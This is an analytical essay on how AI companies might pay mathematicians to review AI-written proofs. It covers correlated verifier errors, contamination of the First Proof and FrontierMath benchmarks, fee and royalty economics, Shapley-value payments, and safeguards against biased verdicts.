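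*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of programming, is more reassuring. It argues that models can learn from noisy rewards, but it also reports that a verifier can recognize most correct programs and still be a poor source of rewards. The researchers trained only once with each verifier, so they couldn't establish which of its errors harmed the training.

In mathematics, the closest evidence concerns final answers. Companies have often rewarded models for getting the right number, whatever their reasoning, because a program can check it. Dekoninck and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30% of its score on such problems when it also had to give a valid proof, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8%. The comparison shows that a model can do well when only its answers are checked and much worse when its proofs are too, but it doesn't prove that the rewards caused o3's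 weak proofs. Nobody has yet traced a later model's mistake to a reviewer's wrong verdict on a research proof.

### When two checkers miss the same error

A second check is most useful when the second checker tends to notice different things from the first. Let p be the chance that each checker misses a fatal error, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. If ρ is 0, one checker's miss tells us nothing about the other's. If ρ is 1, they always miss the same errors. The chance that both miss an error is

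p² + ρp(1 − p)

The table takes p to be 20%.

| Correlation between the two checkers | Errors that both miss, out of 100 | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 0.39 | 10.2 | 49% |
| 0.8 | 16.8 | 16% |
| 1 | 20.0 | 0% |

The figure of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which measured the average correlation between nine AI judges on a task outside mathematics. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated judges are worth is

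k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For the nine judges, this gives about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above about 2.6.

Two verifiers may miss the same errors because they were trained on the same experts' verdicts, but there are other plausible reasons. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), also about work outside mathematics, found that two different kinds of AI judge made mistakes in the same places. The researchers list shared training, an overly literal reading of the instructions, and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but say their data cannot distinguish between them.

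There is some direct evidence from mathematics. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, describe entering a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. During the contest, two versions of the model gave each proof 16 verdicts, and a separate jury of AI models graded the best proofs afterwards. Both methods put the total at about 32 points, but the official graders gave 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, which the researchers call a "shared blind spot". The official graders gave the other four proofs full marks and these two a total of 2 points out of 14. The AI graders gave these two about 4 points, so the blind spot was small.

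The mistake in the Manin constant paper may be another example. Anthropic and OpenAI models had missed it in 12 rounds of review. If each round independently had a 50% chance of catching it, all 12 would miss it only once in 4,096 cases. The mistake may have been very hard to see, but then repeating similar reviews was a poor way to look for it.

A model can also have the same blind spots when checking a proof as when writing it. DeepSeek started each version of its prover from the latest version of its verifier, so the prover probably lacked whatever the verifier had failed to learn. In the Open Proof Corpus tests, o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs and 85% to 88% of proofs by three other models. Two of the other three models tested were also least accurate when judging their own proofs.

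Comparing models with each other won't reliably reveal these errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looks for contradictions among models' answers and reports that this method fails when the models share a mistaken but internally consistent view. Someone who doesn't share that view has to check the proof to find the error.

Human judges can also share blind spots. The estimate that each Open Proof Corpus judge was wrong 5% of the time assumes that the judges made mistakes independently. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.39, the same rate of agreement would mean each was wrong nearly 9% of the time.

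If a company trains a verifier on the judgements of a subfield's five specialists, then asks the same five to confirm the proofs it accepts, their agreement will be weaker evidence than it looks, because the verifier learned from them what to object to. The studies here didn't measure the correlation between a verifier's misses and those of the experts who trained it, which could be 0.2 or 0.8. A company could find out by keeping some specialists' verdicts out of training, then comparing how often those specialists and the others catch the verifier's mistakes. With only five specialists, though, leaving out even one makes the training set noticeably smaller.

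### First Proof and problems that work only once

A test is contaminated when its problems or answers are in the training data of the model being tested. A contaminated test may measure memory instead of reasoning. Published research problems are especially vulnerable because the first correct solution usually goes online immediately.

The mathematicians who run First Proof tried to avoid this by using problems they had solved but whose answers had never appeared online or in a talk. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), released in February 2026, contains ten questions from their own research, each with a proof of about five pages or less. The organizers encrypted the answers, let anyone try the questions for about a week, and published the answers on 13 February.

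Even so, the organizers couldn't keep everything secret. They had tried about 20 candidate questions on commercial models, with data sharing for training turned off. Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30, and by the organizers' reading of its terms, OpenAI could keep de-identified chats for longer. Martin Hairer, who contributed the first question, had once put a very short sketch of the proof on his homepage. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found it and wrongly described it as a detailed proof. Tammy Kolda set the tenth question, and an AI solution improved on hers. She then found the AI solution's main idea in an earlier paper. The models could search the web, so neither case proves that they had trained on the material, but both show how hard it is to be sure that a solution is new.

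Together, AI systems solved at least six of the ten questions, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. People discussed the solutions on a message board, but nobody formally graded them, and the organizers found some nearly impossible to vet. It was also unclear how much help people had given the models.

First Proof's organizers ran the next round of tests themselves, in June. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that each of four systems got one attempt at every problem, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two read each solution. First Proof gave every referee modest research funding, and had raised money from companies whose systems it considered testing. It also asked contributors not to discuss their problems with AI except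 through services that kept no data. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't available on those terms, so the organizers couldn't check in advance whether it could already solve the problems.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the tests | Participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Grading | Informal discussion | 30 referees | 30 referees, with negative scores for wrong answers |
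| Systems tested | Open to anyone | 4 | 5 |
| Problems solved by at least one system | At least 6 | 7 | 10 |

A published proof or correction can evidently make a test built on closely related problems much easier. Richard Schwartz had spent about four years, on and off, proving a conjecture about paper Möbius bands. For one of First Proof's June problems, he wrote a variant that nobody could settle by quoting his theorem. He thought a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve it fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his argument, and some copied his labels without crediting him for the method. His solution to the variant was still secret, so this wasn't contamination in the strict sense.

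In October the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems. Academics had built it mainly on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, according to First Proof (2026). Each score was two higher than in June, when the OpenAI model was the earlier ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The problems were new, so old answers can't explain the improvement, but the two sets may have differed in difficulty. With only ten problems, one leaked answer could have closed half the gap between the two systems.

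First Proof then published the problems, solutions, referee reports and logs (*Third Batch*, 2026), which lets anyone check the grading but also lets any company train on it. The June and October rounds produced at most 84 refereed solutions. This set is much smaller than the Open Proof Corpus, but it contains expert verdicts on research mathematics, which are much scarcer. A company that trains a verifier on these verdicts can no longer use them to test that verifier.

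Researchers have already reused the problems as tests. Nie and colleagues avoided contamination by testing models released before the problems, which works only for older models. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports a test of a system called Ansatz on the October problems after the answers had been published. The developers kept Ansatz offline so that it could not look up the solutions. Another AI model graded the results by comparing them with the published answers, without checking the proofs, so the scores are not equivalent to First Proof's.

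Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might create and solve only a few suitable test problems a year, and First Proof needs ten more for January 2027. Keeping a test private keeps it useful for longer, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds it. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues point out that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a private collection of problems, and has access to some of its problems and solutions.

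Corrections can spoil tests of reviewing as well as tests of proving. Knowing a correct solution seems to help a reviewer very little. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave eight AI judges the official solutions, the judges' accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points. But a model that has trained on a public note about the sign error in OpenAI's October manuscript may identify that error from memory. Keeping such notes secret would preserve the test but leave readers of the manuscript unaware of the error. A test designer could instead plant new errors in correct proofs, although these may be easier to find than the errors models make themselves.

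## How much to pay, and whether one payment covers reuse

Dividing OpenAI's $5 million pledge by the 719 October manuscripts that remain gives $6,954 each, close to the $7,000 that theHigherGeometer calculated. At $150 an hour, the top of Mercor's advertised range for mathematicians, that would pay one reviewer for 46 hours or two for 23 hours each.

This assumes that all of the money pays for reading, which neither OpenAI nor the Simons Foundation has promised. If half went to the workshops and conferences that EconoTimes lists, $3,477 would remain for each manuscript. Dividing the full pledge by OpenAI's 372 groups of related manuscripts gives a more generous figure of $13,441 per group. A reviewer who has learned the method in one manuscript can probably read the others in its group faster.

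First Proof's June test gives a rough idea of how much refereeing 46 hours would cover. Its 30 referees read 39 solutions of at most 12 pages, mostly at a two-day meeting, and Abouzaid and colleagues assigned two or three referees to each solution. The referees therefore averaged three or four reports each, or four to six hours per report if they worked two eight-hour days. For a 12-page solution, that is two or three pages an hour. At that pace, a 200-page manuscript would take 67 to 100 hours and cost $10,000 to $15,000 at $150 an hour.

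### Who bears the risk of a hard proof

Length is only a rough guide to difficulty. 凤凰网 reports that Justin Solomon, an associate dean at MIT, admitted on a podcast that he gave up on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof within the first few pages. A reviewer may not discover how hard a proof is until after agreeing to read it, and one expected to take 40 hours might take 100.

| Form of payment | Effect of the extra 60 hours | Who bears the risk |
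|---|---|---|
| $150 an hour | The bill rises from $6,000 to $15,000 | Funder |
| Fixed fee of $6,000 | The reviewer's pay falls from $150 to $60 an hour | Reviewer |
| Salary | The employer gets fewer reviews for the same wage | Employer |
| Fixed grant | The reviewer works longer or drops another manuscript | Mostly the reviewer |
| Royalty | The reviewer works longer for the same uncertain share | Reviewer |

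An hourly rate gives the reviewer no reason to hurry, and the funder can't easily tell a hard proof from a slow reviewer. A fixed fee removes that problem, but if it is $6,954 for every manuscript, reviewers will sensibly choose the 12-page ones over the 200-page ones.

Low piece rates also discourage careful reading. Under Kili's 2025 offer of $30 for every ten Lean proofs, a checker would have had to finish one every two minutes to earn $90 an hour. Snorkel paid only for accepted problems, so its contributors also risked working unpaid. When Ericson asked how "probabilistic" the payment was, the recruiter replied that the equivalent hourly rate depended on expertise and could be quite high.

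Salaried mathematicians don't face this risk, and some also share in later profits from their work. Ken Ono took leave from an endowed chair at the University of Virginia to become Axiom Math's founding mathematician, according to Physics Today. His shares in the company give him a claim on its future profits, including any from reusing his work. Outside reviewers usually have neither a company salary nor shares.

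A small grant, unlike a large one, can't cover the extra work of a difficult proof. According to Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant* (2025), the AI for Math Fund gave 29 teams $18 million in its first round, or about $620,000 per team, for tools and training datasets. A mathematician with a single $7,000 award for reading a manuscript would have much less room to underestimate the work.

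Royalties expose reviewers to commercial risk. Suppose a company sets aside 1% of a model's revenue for 1,000 reviewers (these figures are invented). Each reviewer gets $1,000 if the model earns $100 million, and nothing if nobody buys it. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) nevertheless sees advantages in revenue sharing, because only the wealthiest companies could afford to pay everyone who creates training data up front, even at modest rates. Royalties would let smaller companies pay later, and contributors would gain if a model did very well.

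For a single review, a two-stage contract would share the risk better. The funder could pay $1,200 for the first eight hours. The reviewer would then report how hard the proof looks and estimate the remaining time, and the funder would decide whether to continue.

### What reuse could cost a reviewer

A fee that covers the reading may not cover the income a reviewer loses if her review becomes training data. Suppose a review takes 40 hours at $150 an hour, and $6,000 is the least she would accept for the reading alone. A company then trains a model on her review, and for five years the model takes over ten hours a year of checking she would otherwise have sold. Each lost hour costs her $100 rather than $150, because she can spend it on something else worth $50, so she loses $5,000 in total.

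Money she receives today can earn interest, so a future loss counts for less. At 5% interest, with each year's loss at the end of the year, the total in today's money is

1,000/1.05 + 1,000/1.05² + 1,000/1.05³ + 1,000/1.05⁴ + 1,000/1.05⁵ ≈ $4,330

The lowest fee that leaves her no worse off is therefore about $10,330. The loss depends much more on how many hours she loses than on the interest rate. Doubling the rate to 10% would reduce the loss by only about $540.

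| Paid work lost through reuse | Loss in today's money | Lowest acceptable fee |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $6,000 |
| 2 hours a year for five years | $866 | $6,866 |
| 10 hours for one year | $952 | $6,952 |
| 10 hours a year for five years | $4,330 | $10,330 |
| 40 hours a year for five years | $17,318 | $23,318 |

OpenAI's pledge would cover the first three rows if all of it went to reviewers. The calculation ignores any benefit she gets from a better model, which might save her time in her own research. It also counts only the work she loses because of reuse. If reviewers would have lost the same work anyway because models improved for other reasons, there is no loss for a reuse fee to cover.

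### Whether demand for experts falls as models improve

AI companies don't publish how many hours of expert review they buy, so the evidence about demand is indirect. In several 2026 projects, experts read only a small share of the proofs. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared AI-written proofs with human ones. Two experts checked all 29 errors the judge reported and a random 18 of the 371 proofs it had classed as taking a genuinely different route. That is 47 of at least 400 proofs, or no more than 12%. Three of the reported errors were false alarms, because the judge had flagged the omission of a case that the theorem did not require.

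*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of research problems in theoretical computer science, relies even more on AI. GPT-5.5 checks each proof three times, and a proof is accepted if it passes at least twice. One of the researchers reread ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. That is encouraging, but if a quarter of the accepted proofs were wrong, a random sample of ten would still contain no wrong proofs about 6% of the time.

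A small amount of human grading can support a lot of automatic grading. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared AI judges with human grades on 90 proofs. Grades from a single attempt by a small Nemotron model had a correlation of only 0.56 with the human grades, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Combining repeated attempts with two Gemini models raised the correlation above 0.8. Without the human grades, the researchers would not have known that the first method was unusable. But the same 90 grades can test many later AI judges, so the people who supplied them may not get more grading work.

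These projects reduce the human hours spent on each proof, but total hours can still rise if the number of proofs grows. If experts read 12% of the proofs, they will be reading as much as before once there are about 8.5 times as many proofs of the same length. OpenAI published ten papers in August and 722 in October. Checking 12% of those papers would probably be too little, because that rate came from a different kind of project.

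Better models have not yet made referees unnecessary in research mathematics. First Proof used 30 referees in June, when four systems together solved seven of the ten problems, and 30 again in October, when one system alone solved nine. Wrong answers lost marks in October, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this makes the burden of reading them part of the evaluation. New results also need checking. In November, Levent Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up even without an outside force. It came with about 600,000 lines of Lean. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), nobody had independently checked the proof when the notes appeared, and the numerical part was still unreleased.

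Routine work seems most at risk. In 2025 an AI model could already write the sample proofs for Kili's entry test, while in 2026 Mercor advertised for people who can judge research papers. So a loss of ten hours a year is more plausible for someone who grades contest proofs than for a specialist who checks novelty in a small field. This evidence doesn't measure how much of the change comes from training on reviews.

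### Why competition may push the fee back to $6,000

Even if reuse will cost the reviewer $4,330, she may not be able to charge for it. Suppose a company needs 100 reviews to train a verifier, and 300 mathematicians could write them. If she refuses, the company hires somebody else and trains the verifier anyway, so she loses the same future work. She is therefore better off accepting any fee above $6,000 than refusing.

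Her lowest acceptable fee is

6,000 + q × 4,330

dollars, where q is the chance that her refusal would prevent the loss. If she is the only person who can supply the data, q is 1 and she needs $10,330. If q is 1%, she needs only $6,043. Competition among reviewers can then push the fee close to $6,000, even though they all know that reuse will hurt them.

The 200 mathematicians who write no reviews may lose work too. If all 300 lose $4,330 each, the total is about $1.3 million, or $12,990 for each of the 100 reviews. A fee covering everyone's losses would be $18,990, and the company would have to pass some of it on to the mathematicians who reviewed nothing. A separate payment for reuse can compensate the reviewer, but it doesn't by itself compensate her competitors.

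### Contract terms and collective bargaining

If the 300 mathematicians bargained as a group, they could refuse together, and the company would have to consider losing all their reviews. But US antitrust law may treat freelancers who agree on a minimum price as a cartel, while employees can bargain through a union. The company might also train on automatic labels instead, or on reviews from people outside the group. If the group asked for more than a review was worth, nobody would read the manuscript.

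A licence could let everyone read a correction but require permission to train on it. Mathematicians have rarely stated such terms. In *About that Erdős problem*, a post on the blog Silicon Reckoner, a mathematician asks whether everyone who makes their papers freely available on the arXiv preprint server implicitly wants AI to have them too. A written licence would settle that question for new work. But a licence based on copyright generally wouldn't stop a company from recording, in its own words, that a particular step in a proof is false.

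Strict licences could also block useful research. First Proof paid its referees once, in research funding, and published their reports as promised. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) then turned some of the reports into a test for AI graders. The test uses 16 proofs on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and three correct, and combines repeated comments into a list of distinct errors. The referees' single payment therefore covered a second use by another team. A licence could allow this kind of research and still require payment for commercial training, but companies can also learn from openly published research datasets.

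A no-training clause in the reviewer's contract can protect more than copyright does, because it can cover facts, scores and paraphrases as well as wording. It should also cover de-identified data. Axios reported that OpenAI could not rule out that such data from Buckmaster and Alpöge had helped its models.

Such a clause would let the reviewer charge $6,000 for the review and another $4,330 for the right to train on it. If training on the review were worth less than $4,330 to the company, it could buy only the review. However, the clause binds only the company that signs it. OpenAI publishes revised October manuscripts in a public repository, so a competitor could train on the corrected proof without agreeing to anything. The reviewer would also need an audit to know whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

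Under an embargo, the company could use the review immediately to correct the manuscript but would have to wait before training on the review. In the example, a two-year embargo would remove the first two years' losses and reduce the total from $4,330 to $2,470 if the losses still ended after year five. If the embargo postponed all five years of losses instead, the total would fall only to about $3,930. Collas cites an estimate that a frontier model lasts six months, so two years could span four generations of models, and by then the review might be worth little to the company. But an embargo on training wouldn't stop others from using a published correction. Delaying publication of the correction too would leave readers unaware of the error in the meantime.

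### Dividing the money with Shapley values

A company that agreed to share the value of reuse would still have to divide the money among reviewers whose work overlaps. *TripleWin* (2025) proposes using the expected revenue from selling a model to set payments to its data suppliers, then dividing the payments by Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each contributor is paid the average amount they add across all the orders in which the contributors could have joined.

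Suppose reviewers A and B independently report the same false step, and C explains how to repair it. Either error report alone is worth $6,000 to the company, the repair alone $3,000, and a report and the repair together $12,000. The second error report adds no value.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| A, C, B | $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
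| B, A, C | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| B, C, A | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| C, A, B | $9,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| C, B, A | $0 | $9,000 | $3,000 |
| Average | $3,500 | $3,500 | $5,000 |

A rule that paid each reviewer only for what the company would lose without them would give A and B nothing, because either report can replace the other. The Shapley value gives each of them $3,500. In general, reviewer i receives

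φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [V(S with i) − V(S)]

where n is the number of reviewers, S is a group that does not include reviewer i, |S| is the number of people in that group, V is the value of a group's work, and the sum runs over all such groups. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists the properties that make the rule attractive. The payments add up to the total value, equal contributors receive equal amounts, people who add nothing receive nothing, and values from separate tasks can be added together.

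An exact calculation needs the value of every possible group of reviewers, and n reviewers form 2ⁿ groups, including the empty one. Three reviewers form eight groups, and 20 form more than a million. For 719 reviewers, the number of groups has 217 digits. In principle, the company would have to train a model on each group's work and measure the result.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* therefore estimates the average from 64 random orders, using a smaller model and reusing saved results. For 719 reviewers, that could still require about 46,000 evaluations. In the three-reviewer example, an estimate from 64 random orders would typically make A's payment about $455 too high or too low, an error of 13%. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes other shortcuts, including treating a group of contributors as one. Grouping makes the calculation smaller, but the group then needs another rule for dividing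 its share.

The rule can also reward duplicate accounts. If two reviewers report the same error and nobody else contributes, each receives half the money. If one of them reports it again under a second name, the money is split equally three ways and that person collects two thirds.

Reviews may also reach a finished model indirectly, through a verifier and a prover, which makes their value harder to trace. *AME* (2026) criticizes existing methods for focusing on training data and treating contributors alike, when a finished product's value also depends on models and prompts. This criticism applies to reviewers because the company would have to separate their contribution from that of the engineers and the original model.

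Dividing a fixed pool equally, or by hours worked, would be much simpler. In the example, A, B and C would each receive $4,000 if they had worked the same number of hours. A and B would each gain $500 compared with the Shapley division, and C would lose $1,000, but all three could check the calculation without access to the company's model.

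## Whether payment biases the verdict

A check is less useful to everyone else if the company paying for it can influence the result, whatever the fee. A company that has announced a proof has an interest in having it confirmed, and that interest can affect what the public hears even if the reviewers are honest.

### How a company could influence the result

A reviewer who relies on contract work may worry that the company won't hire her again if she writes a harsh report. Suppose she hopes for four more reviews at $6,000 each and thinks reporting a fatal error would cut her chance of getting them from 80% to 60%. With these invented figures, reporting the error costs her $4,800 in expected income, even though her fee for the current review doesn't depend on what she finds. A tenured professor who reviews one manuscript has much less to lose. AGMAI's members avoid this pressure by taking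 no pay, though an unpaid adviser may still value early access to a company's models.

The fee can also depend on the verdict. Hardly anyone would trust a reviewer who is paid only for approving a proof. The link is less obvious when payment depends on whether the company considers the report good enough, but the company may sincerely believe that a report criticizing its proof is a bad one.

Confidentiality terms can mislead readers even if every reviewer is careful and honest. Suppose a proof has a fatal error, and the company hires three reviewers who work independently and each have a 20% chance of missing it. The chance that at least one of them approves the proof is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If the contracts let the company publish an approval and keep any objections private, it can then show readers only the endorsement.

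A company that chooses its own reviewers can bias the verdict without keeping anything secret. It could pick a capable generalist who will check the logic but won't recognize an old idea from the specialist literature. Readers therefore need to know who chose the reviewers, and how. In a Lean community thread that Jiang started about OpenAI's 2025 olympiad results, a member quoted the description "independently graded by three former IMO medalists". Readers can't tell from that phrase who picked the medalists. That mattered little here because the proofs were public and anyone could grade them again.

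A company's influence is most worrying when mathematicians judge a result's novelty or importance, because a generous opinion on either is much harder to refute than a lenient verdict on correctness. Anyone who later finds an error in the proof can expose a lenient verdict, and using a proof assistant leaves checkers little room to be lenient about the logic.

### The FrontierMath case

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a private set of test problems, is a useful precedent for proof checking. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, announced the test on 8 November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that more than 60 mathematicians helped create it and that no model the group tried could solve more than 2% of the problems. The public learned of OpenAI's support only on 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and a new version of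 the FrontierMath paper thanked the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that o3 scored 25.2% and that OpenAI used the result in its marketing.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see every problem and solution, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was preparing for independent tests. Epoch could evaluate any model and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, which it requested before the November announcement and received ahead of the o3 announcement.

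Many contributors did not know who was paying. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, a contractor complained that mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided even emailing about the problems, but nobody had actively told them about OpenAI. According to the post, Epoch did not inform the contractors on 20 December either. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI lab was providing money, but had not done so systematically or named the lab. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming the funder, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. But by Epoch's own account, the agreement allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, so the contract does not explain why some were not told even that.

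Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would be reassuring, because outsiders might be unable to check whether OpenAI kept it. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, by repeatedly testing experimental models on them and keeping the changes that raised the score.

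None of this shows that o3's score was wrong. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought it was legitimate, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen. Epoch was still writing those problems, and the economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would own and see the problem statements. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* later criticized OpenAI for reporting 32% for a model that scored 11% in Epoch's test. OpenAI and Epoch may have tested different versions, so the gap is not evidence of cheating, but it is a good reason to want an outside score.

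Epoch admitted its mistake and promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the original collection. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, however, Epoch alone owns a newer collection of unsolved problems, launched in July 2026. Anyone can buy the programs that check the answers, though OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. The 68 problems in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) are stated in Lean. Computer checking leaves less for a paid judge to decide, but it limits the collection of unsolved problems to those whose answers a program can verify.

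### Trials of paid peer review

Two journals have tested whether paying referees changes their work. For six months, *Critical Care Medicine* alternated between ordinary invitations and offers of $250, according to *Would You Review More Papers for $250?* *Biology Open* recruited 80 reviewers who promised to respond quickly. It paid some £220 per manuscript and others £600 a quarter for up to three manuscripts, according to EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025).

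| | *Critical Care Medicine* | *Biology Open* pilot, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 715 invited reviewers | 20 manuscripts |
| Comparison | Alternating invitations with and without the offer | Two editors' manuscripts against the usual process |
| Invitations accepted | 53% with the offer, 48% without | Reviewers had agreed in advance |
| Typical review time | 11 days with the offer, 12 without | 4.6 working days, against 38 |
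| Quality of reports | No difference | Adequate |

The acceptance rates come from Slashdot's *Publishers Trial Paying Peer Reviewers*, a summary of a report in *Nature*. With about 358 people in each group, a five-point difference could easily be due to chance. The abstract of the trial's paper, *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025), does report a modest increase in the share of invited reviewers who completed a review. Editors graded 205 of the 333 reviews and found no difference in quality between the groups.

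The improvement at *Biology Open* was much larger, but the pilot can't separate the effect of payment from that of recruiting willing reviewers beforehand. It also wasn't randomized. According to *Fast & Fair peer review*, it included every manuscript assigned to two of the journal's ten academic editors. The journal expanded the scheme in April 2025, and Journal Metrics reports that acceptance and rejection rates stayed broadly similar to those under conventional review. This result is the most relevant to bias because it suggests that a fee alone doesn't make referees more lenient.

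Neither trial can show what happens when the payer wants a particular answer, because the journals had not written the papers and referees did not have to recommend acceptance to get paid. *Biology Open* does withhold the fee if a review is late or an editor considers it poor, according to Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days*. An editor with no stake in the paper can reasonably have that power, but an AI company could use it to avoid paying for criticism it disliked.

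An earlier experiment at the journal *Scientific Reports* came closer, because the money came from authors who wanted their papers accepted. They could pay $750 for a decision within three weeks. An outside service, Rubriq, organized the reviews and paid referees a reported $100 each, while professional editors made the decisions. Times Higher Education reports that the trial covered 40 papers, and that 150 of the journal's editors pledged to resign if it adopted the scheme permanently. Their protest suggests that academics distrust authors' money even when it passes through an intermediary, but it doesn't show whether the money changed any verdicts.

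### Flat fees and bounties for errors

A flat fee pays the reviewer the same whether she approves or refutes a proof, but it pays her nothing extra for looking harder. A bounty for each error found gives her a reason to look for errors, even if the company would prefer not to hear about them.

The difficulty is that fatal errors seem to be rare in the October manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722, so a $1,000 bounty for each would have been worth, on average,

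1,000 × 3/722 ≈ $4.16

per manuscript read. To cover $6,000 of reading, the bounty would have to be

6,000 × 722/3 ≈ $1.44 million

per error. Even this assumes that the reader finds every such error and reports it before anyone else does.

Withdrawals are only a lower bound on serious errors, because readers may not have found every error yet and OpenAI repaired some faulty proofs instead of withdrawing them. But all three withdrawals came from a single sign error, for which a strict bounty might pay only once.

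| What earns the bounty | Average value of a $1,000 bounty per manuscript | Bounty needed to cover $6,000 of reading |
|---|---|---|
| The sign error, counted once | $1.39 | $4.3 million |
| Each of the 3 withdrawals | $4.16 | $1.4 million |
| Each of the 3 withdrawals and 14 early revisions | $23.55 | $255,000 |
| Serious errors in 5% of manuscripts (an invented rate) | $50 | $120,000 |

The third row is generous, because one of the changes in those revisions was only an updated citation. A bounty for smaller mistakes would pay out much more often, since the Stanford error-checking system found some in every OpenAI preprint it checked. If every manuscript contained one mistake that qualified, a $6,000 bounty would cover the cost of the reading. But readers could then run an AI model over the manuscripts and claim bounties for the easy mistakes without reading the difficult arguments.

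A bounty also pays nothing for confirming that a proof is right, which is what later authors most often need to know. If nobody claims it, they can't tell whether ten specialists read the proof carefully or none did. FrontierMath already had an error-bounty programme in 2024, when second reviews of a sample suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A month later Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the collection. FrontierMath is an imperfect comparison for public manuscripts, because most people who might have wanted a bounty couldn't see the problems.

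A flat fee with a bonus for serious errors would work better than either payment alone. In the earlier example, a reviewer expected to lose $4,800 in future work by reporting a fatal error. A $4,800 bonus would cancel that loss and, at the October withdrawal rate, would add only about $20 to the average cost of a review. A third party would have to decide which errors qualify, since the company saves money if an error is called minor and the reviewer gains if it is called fatal.

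### Safeguards for an independent verdict

If a foundation assigns and pays the reviewers, the company cannot select lenient ones, and a critical reviewer has less reason to fear for her next contract. The companies' money for the $15 million programme will go through the Simons Foundation, which makes this arrangement possible. But the FrontierMath mathematicians also worked for an outside organization, Epoch, and OpenAI had influence through its contract with Epoch, which gave OpenAI ownership, privileged access and control over public disclosure. The agreement between a company and a foundation therefore needs to be public, and it should give the company no say over individual reviews. A foundation that hopes for another donation may still hesitate to embarrass its donors, so it would help if the companies committed several years' funding in advance.

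First Proof went further and didn't tell its referees which system had written each solution. That works when several systems attempt the same problems, but it wouldn't work for the October manuscripts because everyone knows who produced them.

Publishing every report would stop a company from showing only the favourable ones, provided readers know how many reviews took place. The foundation could list each review when commissioning it, so that a missing report would be obvious. If one of three reviewers approved a false proof, readers would also see the two objections. A junior mathematician may not want to sign a report refuting a proof from a company that might one day employ her. The foundation could publish her report anonymously, but that would make it harder for her to get academic credit for it.

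Some companies will still hire reviewers directly, and those reviewers need a contractual right to publish a negative finding. The contract could give the company two weeks to correct or withdraw the manuscript first, but no power to block publication. It should also let reviewers disclose who paid them, which Epoch could not do freely in 2024. OpenAI voluntarily conceded that one of its First Proof attempts was probably wrong, but readers can't rely on companies to always disclose their mistakes. The right to publish is weaker than automatic publication, because a reviewer who hopes for more work may not use it.
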